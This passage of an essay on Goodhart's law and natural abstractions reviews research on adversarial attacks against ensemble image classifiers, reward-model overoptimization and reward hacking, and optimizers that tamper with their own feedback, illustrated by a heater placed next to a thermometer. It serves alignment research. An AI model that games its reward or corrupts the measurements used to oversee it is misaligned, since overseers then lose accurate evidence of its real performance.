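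*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are independent of the true value, the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how heavy the error's tail is. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options as the required score rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options instead rises without limit.

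One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging enough independent evaluations to smooth out a heavy tail, but doubted that anyone could get truly independent ones. Averaging doesn't solve the problem even when the evaluations are independent. If one of nine evaluations is too high by 9,000 and the rest are accurate, the average is still too high by 1,000.

A median handles this case much better. The median of nine readings is the fifth highest, so it stays within the range of the uncorrupted readings as long as no more than four are corrupt. Suppose each reading has an independent 1% chance of being wildly too high. There is about a 9% chance that at least one of the nine is wrong, which is enough to spoil an average. Spoiling the median takes at least five wrong readings, and the chance of that is about one in 80 million. In the toy model with nine independent readings,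 switching to the median would only reduce the real share of the gain from 90% to about 86%.

Even with the same average error, a median can have a much thinner tail than a single reading. If the chance of an error larger than t falls like 1/t³ for each reading, it falls like 1/t¹⁵ for the median of nine. That tail is still heavy, so the theorem of Kwa and colleagues would still apply in the limit, but the search would have to be far stronger before it stopped helping.

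This argument depends on the errors being independent. If a common fault spoils all nine readings in one option out of 10,000, a search through a million options will find about 100 such cases, but has only about a 1% chance of finding an option with five separate faults. An optimizer will therefore find the common fault.

It isn't clear how often AI systems have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score text roughly as people would. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring strings of text found no extreme scores. Yet others had found that optimizing small reward models too hard reduces real quality, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true value.

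This kind of dependence can stop a search from finding better options. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a bell curve with variance 1. The proxy is exact when the true value is above 1 or below −1, and has a bell-curve error with variance 4 in between. A very high score then almost always comes from an error on a mediocre option, because options that good are even rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected options tends to 0, though a direct calculation gives 1. In a model from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors coincide with low true values, and optimization drives the true value toward zero. Redundancy doesn't rule out either pattern, since every reading could be least reliable on the same options.

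### A redundant concept that is easy to fake

Redundancy limits how many readings a single change can spoil, but not how easily an optimizer can spoil each one. In the earlier example, two random bit strings share only their parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd). Parity is an exact natural latent, but even if each string is 100 bits long, an optimizer needs to flip only one bit in a string to reverse the reading from that string.

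In two other strings of 100 bits, every bit records the same coin flip. The result is also an exact natural latent and contains one bit of information. But if the reading is a majority vote within the string, an optimizer must flip 51 bits to reverse it. Adding strings makes both concepts harder to fake, but faking the coin flip still requires changing 51 times as many bits as faking the parity. With nine strings and a majority vote among their readings, the optimizer needs to flip five bits to fake the parity and 255 to fake the coin flip.

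A defender can reply that nobody uses concepts like parity because noise destroys them so easily. If random noise flips each bit of one string with a probability of 1%, the string's parity is right only about 57% of the time. A concept this fragile would hardly be redundant in a noisy world, so any concept that people can read from many places has presumably already survived a lot of noise.

The reply works for random disturbances, but an optimizer chooses its disturbances. Suppose a reading adds up 10,000 inputs. Moving each input up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the total by about 1, because most of the changes cancel. Moving them all up by 0.01 raises the total by 100. A reading can therefore be reliable under ordinary noise and still fail when someone deliberately makes equally small changes.

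### Copies in the world, in a network and across models

People use "redundancy" for three arrangements, and the definition of a natural latent includes only the first. In the first, the world contains several copies of the same information, as when nine thermometers measure the temperature of one room. In the second, many neurons in a single network carry the same concept, like nine displays wired to one thermometer. In the third, several models read the same input, like nine people looking at one thermometer. In ordinary conditions, the readings agree in all three arrangements.

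If someone holds a match under one of nine thermometers, comparing it with the other eight reveals the error. If there is only one thermometer, nine displays connected to it, or nine people reading it, will all give the same false temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell's condition requires each observable to determine the latent, so it concerns separate parts of the world, like the nine thermometers. Copies of a concept inside a network can still protect against internal faults, as extra displays help if one breaks. Using several models can protect against the quirks of a single training run, although separately trained models shared many mistakes in the judge panels. Neither protects against a false input that every copy or model reads the same way.

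Even redundant copies in the world don't help if they all reach the system through one channel. A robot with one camera can see hundreds of patches of a gear, each showing how fast it is turning. If the robot puts a screen in front of the camera and plays a video of a faster gear, every patch will show the same false speed. Taking the median won't help because the patches all agree. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that, without some limit on corruption, a program can't distinguish a situation with no corrupt sources from one in which all sources are consistently corrupt.

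A shared decoder, a single program that turns all the readings into a final estimate, creates a similar weakness at a later stage. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples of Goodhart's law is a teacher who changes students' grades, which alters the measure of learning but not what the students have learned. Setting nine exams instead of one doesn't prevent this if the teacher can edit the final grade.

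A trained decoder might also ignore most of the copies. If nine cues always agree in the training data and each is perfectly clear, a decoder that uses only one of them is as accurate as one that uses all nine, so training to reduce error doesn't favor the safer decoder. If the cues were noisy, combining them would reduce error, but the easiest combination to learn may be something like an average, which a single extreme cue can move.

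Separate sensors and separate decoders would avoid some of these problems, but a system that acts on a concept usually has to combine the readings, and an optimizer that can alter the combined reading doesn't need to fool the sensors. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes a way to remove the reward for tampering. The program takes one action but receives feedback on another, which is chosen separately. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the inflated score goes to whichever action is under review, so the action that tampered gains no special advantage.

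## Have redundant measurements held up when something optimized against them?

Researchers have optimized against redundant measurements mainly in two settings, image classifiers and the models that score a language model's answers. In both, redundancy made the measurements somewhat harder to exploit, but the optimizer still found errors that they shared.

### A classifier built to resist Goodhart's law

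An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within a fixed limit on the size of the alteration. In a common test with small photographs, the attack may change each of a pixel's color values by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. At that limit, an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy is about zero.

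Engineers usually raise robust accuracy with adversarial training, which adds altered images and their correct labels to the training data. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried redundancy instead, aiming to build an "anti-Goodhart ensemble", a group of readings that would stay accurate when someone tried to fool it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan began by giving the network four versions of each image at once, measuring 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small random shifts added to each. This was meant to imitate how people see an object many times, with varying sharpness, as their eyes move.

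They also fitted a separate probe to each layer of the network and used the probes' classifications as votes. When they altered a picture of a dog so that the last layer classified it as a car, the probes on most earlier layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly fooled layers at a similar depth. An attacker would apparently have to fool several groups of layers separately.

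The last part was the voting rule. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned ten networks from the same starting point and found that neither the average nor the median of the networks' scores helped much. Robust accuracy at the usual limit was about zero with either. Even a median fails if an attacker who can inspect all ten networks finds one change that fools most of them. Their own rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score among the layers for each class.

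The best version combined three such networks. Its robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of ten kinds of object, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds. The leading models with adversarial training had reached about 74% and 43%.

The changes that fooled this classifier also often resembled the new class, whereas the change that makes an ordinary classifier call a "dog" a "car" looks like faint static. Starting from a blank image and maximizing the score for "cat" produced an image with the features of a cat. A defender of natural abstractions would hope for this result, because the easiest way to raise a class's score seemed to be to give the image that class's actual features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized that, in general, a model is robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people.

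### What the first tests missed

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its creators' public code and retested it on 100 images from each set.

| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89% | 64% |
| Standard attacks, as in the original evaluation | 62% | 48% |
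| Strongest attacks by Zhang and colleagues | 11% | 14% |

Gradient masking had distorted the original evaluation. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A defense masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't point toward them. The attack then searches in the wrong direction and fails, which makes the classifier look robust.

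Zhang and colleagues traced the masking to two parts of the defense. The random noise changed the gradient every time the classifier ran, and CrossMax made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples even without the noise. When they averaged out the noise and searched for adversarial examples against a version with a plain average in place of CrossMax, many of these also fooled the complete defense. Small changes could therefore still fool enough layers at once, and the voting rule had mostly made those changes harder to find.

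A unit test, a small check with a known right answer, would have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a nearby adversarial example. A good enough attack should then always succeed, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

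The first version of the re-evaluation also had a mistake. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could far exceed the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed an example with changes of 83 steps instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now check the finished images with a separate program. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

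Fort maintains that the defense keeps some real robustness when attacks stay within the limit. The corrected figures of 11% and 14% support this, since they are well above zero, but they are far below the original claims. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the 72% version because its code was not public. It used the same components, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

### Why recognizable changes are weak evidence

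Attacks on many robust classifiers look meaningful to people, but a classifier isn't necessarily robust because attacks on it look meaningful. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defense, ME-Net, which also had recognizable perturbations but turned out to have low robustness. Their own successful attacks on the newer defense produced some changes that were recognizable and others that were not.

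If a search for images with a high "cat" score produces a recognizable cat, then drawing a cat is one way to raise the score. To be robust, the score must also not rise under small, meaningless changes, and a search that can redraw the whole picture provides little evidence about that.

The way a search builds an image can also make the result recognizable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimized images against ordinary classifiers and against CLIP, a network that matches images to text, without using any of their own defenses. They got recognizable pictures by building each one as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. Natural images have a similar structure, so this method favors natural-looking results even when the classifier is easy to fool.

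The experiment also tested only a limited kind of redundancy. All four versions came from one image, which the attacker controlled. All the layers belonged to one network, and each layer's activations depended on those of earlier layers. The failure is therefore evidence against relying on redundant readings within one model, but not against comparing separate measurements of the world.

### Measuring overoptimization in reward models

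Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then use its scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising but the answers get worse.

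Measuring this with human judges would take many judgments, so researchers usually use a larger "gold" reward model as the standard for good answers. They train smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers, optimize against a proxy, and then check the results with the gold model.

In the latest such study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used it to choose among as many as 8,192 answers. The largest improvement in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the improvement by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional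 to the logarithm itself fit almost as well, but any faster growth fit much worse.

Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for an idealized case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K is the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, which measures how much the model was optimized. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimization can't raise the limit, because the data doesn't contain enough information to identify better answers. Collecting more judgments of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a proxy withstand more optimization.

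The method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion weights, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. As optimization increased, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the improvement in gold score fit the formula

improvement = d(α − βd), where d = √K

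The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline in the gold score.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the toy model of redundant readings, can't explain why the gold score fell. With such errors, true quality would keep rising with the proxy score.

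Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on ordinary comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this were true of all proxies, a natural abstraction would be no more robust than an equally accurate rival. But they compared only models of one family that had learned the same task in the same way.

### Do several reward models do better than one?

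The obvious defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyzed an optimizer that uses the average score of n reward models, with a fixed penalty for moving away from the original language model. They proved that as n grows, the quality of the result approaches what a perfect reward model would give, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero for every answer. That assumption is false if, for example, every model tends to overrate long answers, and the paper leaves such shared biases for future work.

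Shared errors are also hard to detect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part that all the judges share, which averaging can't remove, and a part specific to that judge. Disagreement among the judges reveals only the specific parts. For example, if five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges overrated it by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a known right answer.

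Afrin and Shihab then tested five judges on school-level math problems, where the right answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and they used the judges' combined score to select one. About 3% of the answers were right. On 120 test problems, selecting by the average of the five judges' scores gave a right answer 10% of the time. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%, because the other problems had no right answer among the 32.

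The five judges together selected a right answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a margin of error from almost 0 to 6 points. Combining the judges also substantially reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than the plain average. The test covered one task and one weak language model, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger systems.

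Two studies from 2023 reached more definite conclusions, which partly conflict. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold model with 7 billion weights. They trained five proxies on the same data from the same pretrained network, varying only the random choices in the final stage of training. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the gold model's judgments to imitate disagreement among people.

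"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three ways of combining the scores from several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty eliminated overoptimization. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the judgments were noisy. The plain average still overoptimized with noisy judgments.

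Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, and that larger penalty made the final answers noticeably worse. In these experiments, redundancy let optimization improve the answers much more than a single proxy did.

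Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used real human comparisons and varied the random choices made in both the final stage of training and pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text. For each task and network size, they pretrained five networks and made five reward models from each. All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

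Groups of reward models worked better when their members had been pretrained separately. When a single reward model chose among summaries of online posts, a larger evaluator rated its choices above the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that had been pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell as training continued, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained groups.

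But even reward models that were pretrained separately shared some errors. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries became twice as long and copied much longer passages from the original post. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summary less useful. All the reward models in a group gave these changes higher scores, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

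Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that differences between reward models' scores are informative for answers similar to the training data. Optimization can produce very different answers, and on those all the models may extend the same pattern too far. For example, if slightly longer summaries were slightly better in the training data, every model may give very long ones extremely high scores.

The choice of evaluator may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Coste and colleagues defined quality as whatever their gold model preferred. If that model shared the proxies' errors, such as overrating lists, answers that exploited those errors would count as improvements, and the ensemble would look safer than it was. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in their own work. A second evaluator, which had not learned from the same human comparisons, showed more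 overoptimization than the first.

### How the results compare with the toy model

The reward-model results fit the toy model of redundant readings, in which correlated errors limit how much averaging can help. Pretraining the models separately helped more than varying only the final stage of training, presumably because it made their errors less correlated.

In an earlier experiment with models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average error correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because they measured the errors against another model's scores, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all the judges.

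Afrin and Shihab also proved a bound that can be combined with such figures to predict how much search inflates scores. If the errors have light tails and average zero, the score of the top-scoring answer out of k overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln k) on average. Here v measures the spread of the panel's average error and equals its variance if the errors follow a bell curve. Four independent judges would cut v to a quarter of a single judge's and halve the bound. Four judges worth only 1.5 independent ones would cut v to two thirds and lower the bound by about 18%.

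Better voting rules can't do much about errors that every judge makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between voting rules. Kohli, who measured the nine-judge panels, found that established methods of weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when given the right answers. The main exception is the cautious rules that worked for Coste and colleagues, which can help when at least one reward model gives a bad answer a low score, but not when all of them score it too highly.

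The toy model is too optimistic in assuming that the correlation between errors is the same for every option. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more about how to rank answers overall, but they still agreed in rewarding lists and length. The average correlation between errors on ordinary answers can therefore be low even when the optimizer exploits the few errors that all the models share.

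Such errors are not especially rare. On Kohli's main set of 1,000 questions, all nine judges were wrong on 51, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Nobody had chosen the questions to fool the judges. An optimizer that could choose among the 1,000 could fool the whole panel with any of those 51, and adding a tenth judge would protect against only the ones it got right.

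## Do the guarantees survive optimization beyond ordinary cases?

Panels of judges and groups of reward models failed on particular cases that their average accuracy did not reveal. The natural latent theorems have a similar weakness because both of their error measures are averages over the training distribution. A state of the world that almost never occurs barely affects either average, no matter how wrong the readings are in that state.

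### One state in a million

The redundancy error for an observable Xi is an average over the values x that it can take:

H(L | Xi) = sum over x of P(Xi = x) × H(L | Xi = x)

Suppose that in ordinary states any one observable determines the latent. In one state in a million, the observables diverge, and seeing one of them leaves up to 10 bits of uncertainty about the latent, as much as a choice among 1,024 equally likely values. These states add at most 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001 bits to the error. If an observable doesn't show whether the state is one of the rare ones, that uncertainty can add another 0.00002 bits. The latent is still natural by any practical standard.

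Now suppose a search draws a million states at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. The chance that it draws at least one rare state is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If rare states score highest, the search keeps one whenever it draws one. The average uncertainty in the chosen state can then reach about 6.3 bits, more than 600,000 times what the rare states contributed before.

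The rare states need not score highest, but Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why high scores and broken relationships often go together, both forms of extremal Goodhart. First, the learned relationship may be too simple. A straight line may fit the observed range well because the curvature there is slight, but selection then moves to where the curvature matters. Second, the relationship itself may change. Someone may correctly learn how wind speed varies with height near the ground, but the relationship is different above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, and more data from near the ground would not have helped.

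### How quickly a search uses up the guarantee

A simple bound, not taken from any published source, shows how much damage this kind of search can do. Let P be the training distribution, and let Q be the distribution of the state the search selects after drawing N states from P.

1. The search can select a state x only if at least one of its N draws is x, and the probability of that is at most N × P(x). So Q(x) ≤ N × P(x) for every state, whatever the search is looking for.
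2. The redundancy error is the average of −log₂ P(L | Xi), which measures how surprising the latent's value is to someone who has seen Xi. For a latent with discrete values, this is never negative.
3. If no state becomes more than N times as likely, the average of a quantity that is never negative can't become more than N times as large.

An error of ε under the training distribution can therefore grow to at most N × ε after the search. In the rare-state example, N is a million and ε is 0.00001 bits, so the error can be at most 10 bits, and it is actually 6.3 bits.

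In Carol's coin example, the redundancy error was 0.058 bits, and uncertainty about the median can't exceed 1 bit. The bound reaches 1 bit when N is about 17, and from there on it gives no information. Seventeen samples is a very weak search, since some of the reward-model experiments drew more than 10,000.

This is an upper bound, and the actual error could be smaller. Suppose Carol draws 17 coins, flips two batches with each, and keeps the coin whose second batch has the most heads. She will almost certainly keep a heavily biased coin, and the two medians will agree, so the search has made the latent more redundant. If she instead keeps the coin whose second batch is closest to an even split, a rough calculation gives an error of about 0.6 bits, ten times the original. The error depends on whether the search tends to select doubtful cases, which the theorems don't address.

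Greater redundancy does let a concept withstand more search. With a million flips in each batch instead of 1,000, the error falls to about 0.0018 bits, and the bound stays meaningful until N is roughly 550. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips, so a thousand times as much data allows about 32 times as much search. To keep the bound meaningful for the best of a million samples, Carol would need more than three trillion flips in each batch.

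The inequality Q(x) ≤ N × P(x) also holds whether or not a feature is natural, so a model-specific feature with the same average error as a natural latent gets the same ceiling. Their errors could still be spread differently over states, which the average doesn't show. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that limited models, limited data and imperfect training guarantee some systematic departure from a trained system's intended objective. It adds that without a mathematical description of these departures, nobody can tell which are harmless and which will become failures under strong optimization.

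Mediation is more fragile than redundancy, because a search can create a connection between observables where none existed. Suppose two fair coins are independent. A constant then mediates between them with zero error, so a bound of N times that error is also zero. But if a search flips both coins twice and keeps a matching pair when it gets one, the result matches three times in four, and seeing one coin gives about 0.19 bits of information about the other. With more tries, this approaches a full bit.

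A different limit applies here. Beirami and Agarwal, in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, study a formula that earlier work had treated as the exact KL divergence between the best of N samples and the original distribution:

ln N − (N − 1)/N

They show that the formula is really an upper bound. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a distribution within D of one that satisfies the mediation condition exactly must satisfy it to within D. So if a latent mediates exactly before the search, its mediation error afterward is at most the formula's value. That limit is 0.28 bits for the best of two, which is consistent with the 0.19 bits for the coins. It rises to 2.7 bits for the best of 17 and 18.5 for the best of a million.

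### Other kinds of optimizer

Best-of-N search is a comparatively gentle optimizer because every option it considers comes from the training distribution. Reinforcement learning and gradient-based search have no such restriction. Even if a penalty limits KL divergence from the original model, optimizers with the same divergence can carry very different risks. The best of 1,000 samples is at most 8.5 bits from the original distribution, and it produces a one-in-a-million state at most 0.1% of the time. Another optimizer with the same divergence could produce such states nearly half the time if its only change to the distribution were to make them more likely.

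One remedy is to pick at random from, for example, the top 1% of options instead of taking the maximum. A program that does this is called a quantilizer. No option becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so an average error of ε grows to at most 100ε, however many options the program can search. However, it usually passes over the very best options. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, find that ordinary best-of-N selection remains open to reward hacking, in which answers earn high scores without being good. They propose a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking and remains statistically optimal. Methods like these protect good and bad proxies alike, so they complement natural abstractions but are not evidence for them.

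If a latent is exactly redundant, ε is zero and states in which the observables disagree about it have zero probability, so sampling from the training distribution can never produce one. But in real systems, every combination of values of X1 and X2 has some chance of occurring, however small, so the only exactly redundant latent is a constant. An optimizer that acts on the world can make the unlikely combinations happen.

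### Heating the gas beside the thermometer

The temperature of a gas is a natural latent only while every region of the gas gives the same estimate of it. Suppose a machine must raise the temperature of a gas in a closed container, and its score is the reading of a thermometer in one corner. The machine could heat the whole container, but it would use far less energy by putting a small heater next to the thermometer.

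With the heater on, the corner might be at 60 degrees and the far end at 20. The thermometer is accurate, since the gas around it really is at 60 degrees. But the container no longer has a single temperature, because the optimizer has broken the constraint that made the concept natural. Each small region may still be close enough to equilibrium to have its own temperature, so it is unclear which one the instruction to raise "the temperature" refers to. People would probably choose an average over the container, but that would be a new decision about what they want, and Theorem 1 doesn't settle it.

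Comparing distant thermometers would expose this trick, just as it would expose the match held under one of nine thermometers. But that defense depends on what happens when the regions stop agreeing, and the theorems assume that they agree.

In their account of causal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several interventions that would look the same to someone watching only the thermometer. A regulator can manipulate the metric directly, as the heater in the corner does. The regulator can also control something that lies between the goal and the metric, which breaks the connection and may leave the goal unchanged, or act on a shared cause of both. Their example is two tests whose scores are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher drills every student in test-taking, scores may rise on both tests, but differences in that skill no longer link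 them, so a high score on one is probably weaker evidence of a high score on the other. In all these cases, the regulator's action itself changes the relationship, even if the regulator hasn't misunderstood anything.

Mediation implies something similar for a natural latent. Once the latent is fixed, any remaining variation in one region is specific to that region. Suppose the machine actually heats the whole container until it reaches the highest temperature the equipment allows. From then on, the thermometer can read higher only because of a local fluctuation or interference near the sensor, so optimizing the reading further will only increase its error. In this respect a natural latent is no safer than any other target. Designers would need to know when the real quantity has reached its limit and stop optimizing there.

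### Concepts that hold in more than one world

If the problem is that the errors are averages over one distribution, we could require a concept to be natural over several, including the one that the optimizer will bring about. Small differences between distributions can greatly change which concepts are natural. The million-bit disagreement in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* concerns a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, so for that agent the whole message is a natural latent. The other is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise, so for that agent a constant is natural, with an error of less than a billionth of a bit. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. A random search would need about a quadrillion samples to move from one world to the other, but a technician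 could do it in an afternoon by repairing the channel.

The post also describes a partial remedy, building the latent by redrawing each observable at random, given the others. In the channel example, latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in content, but what they imply about the observables differs by only about 100 bits. A later addition proves a general bound of this kind, though it gets worse as the number of observables grows. One commenter questioned whether concepts should be stable under such changes, since a short scientific paper can rightly overturn how people think about a large system. The commenter also suggested measuring the distance between two distributions by whether the same actions work well in both. This would take interventions into account, which seems closer to what alignment needs.

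A post from the same project, *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, addresses the case of several distributions directly. It was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. The setup is a mixture of distributions P1, P2 and so on over the same observables, with weights α1, α2 and so on that add up to 1. A fixed rule assigns the latent its value from the observables. The claim is that if the latent is natural over the mixture, and remains natural when the weights change, then it is natural over each distribution separately.

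For redundancy, the result is sound and doesn't even need the robustness assumption. The redundancy error of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors in its components, so

error in component j ≤ (error in the mixture) / αj

Let P1 be the ordinary world and P2 the world after optimization. If the mixture is half and half, the error in the optimized world is at most twice the overall error, which is a useful guarantee. If the optimized world has a weight of one in a million and the overall error is 0.00001 bits, the limit on the error there is 10 bits, as in the rare-state example. A designer who wants protection must therefore give optimized states a substantial weight when checking that a concept is natural. Adversarial training does something similar for image classifiers, with the same drawback that designers have to produce the troublesome states before the optimizer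 does.

For mediation, the guarantee depends on what "robustly" means. In the strong version, the latent must satisfy the conditions to within ε for every choice of weights. This includes putting all the weight on one component, so the bound follows immediately. But a designer could check that assumption only by testing the optimized world itself. The weaker version requires only that a slight change in the weights at the given mixture leaves the error unchanged to first order. The post's proof of the same bound from this version goes wrong where it replaces averages over one component with averages over each component in turn.

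A counterexample that is not in the post uses two coins, which always match in one world and never match in the other. In an equal mixture of the two worlds, seeing one coin gives no information about the other, so a constant is an exact natural latent. The error is at its minimum there, so it is also flat. But in either world alone, one coin determines the other, and the constant has a mediation error of one bit. The weaker assumption therefore gives no guarantee about mediation in the optimized world.

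The theorem may still be a useful guide to finding good concepts. A commenter considered a collection of observations made up of 99% red cars and 1% red apples. A latent that is natural over this collection would mostly describe cars. Requiring it to stay natural as the share of apples rises to 100% removes what is specific to cars or apples and leaves redness, which might then apply to red ink without further work. Testing concepts across deliberately varied conditions should remove many accidental features, but optimization may favor conditions that nobody thought to include.

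### Does the most face-like face look like a face?

A long-running argument among alignment researchers depends on the same difference between ordinary and extreme cases. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. She compares human values to human faces. Networks can generate convincing faces, though people might have expected a machine to leave out something essential when it learned such a complicated concept.

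A critic replied that this shows only that a network can learn what faces are, and that the most face-like image possible would not look human. A defender responded with a face generator, which turns random numbers into pictures. Setting all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, produced a normal face. Others objected that the critic had meant the image that a face *recognizer* scores highest. A system that pursues a goal has to judge how good each option is, and the danger comes from the options it rates too highly.

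The two sides were discussing different operations, and the evidence differs for each. When researchers simply adjust an image to maximize a recognition network's response, they tend to get noise and dense, meaningless patterns. More careful methods do much better. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produced varied, recognizable pictures in many styles by optimizing against models trained to recognize images rather than create them. This counts against the view, shared by some defenders, that a recognizer contains too little information to produce a good picture. But like the recognizable cat that Fort and Lakshminarayanan produced, these pictures are weak evidence that the concept resists optimization, because a vast number of unrecognizable images may also produce a strong response.

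Even the most probable image can look wrong. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Normally the model draws one of the many images that could lie behind the noise, but Karczewski and colleagues steered it toward the most probable one. Steering from an early stage, with a lot of noise left, produced blank images. Steering from a middle stage produced cartoon-like drawings, though the training data contained no cartoons, and steering from a late stage produced blurry pictures. The steered images had a far higher probability density than anything the models normally produce, and blurring an ordinary image raised its density too. On a set of face photographs, the models' density estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the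 image, with simpler images scoring higher.

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows why. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. Typical sequences have about 600 heads, and there are so many of them that together they make up nearly all the probability. The defender's zero setting avoided this problem because the most probable *input* to a generator need not produce the most probable image.

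Defenders have a better reply, that a capable system needn't maximize anything of this sort. Face generators work well because they draw typical samples. A planner could likewise sample from the plans it would expect to see if it knew the plan turned out well. Some add that people look for friends, not for whatever most strongly triggers their sense of friendship, and that they avoid ways of planning that would fool them. Critics answer that many AI designs contain a search for the highest-valued plan, and that such a search will exploit flaws in the valuation without any intention to cheat. Training may correct the flaws the search finds at that stage, but new surroundings can expose others. Both descriptions fit some possible systems, so the face example can't settle which one future AI will resemble.

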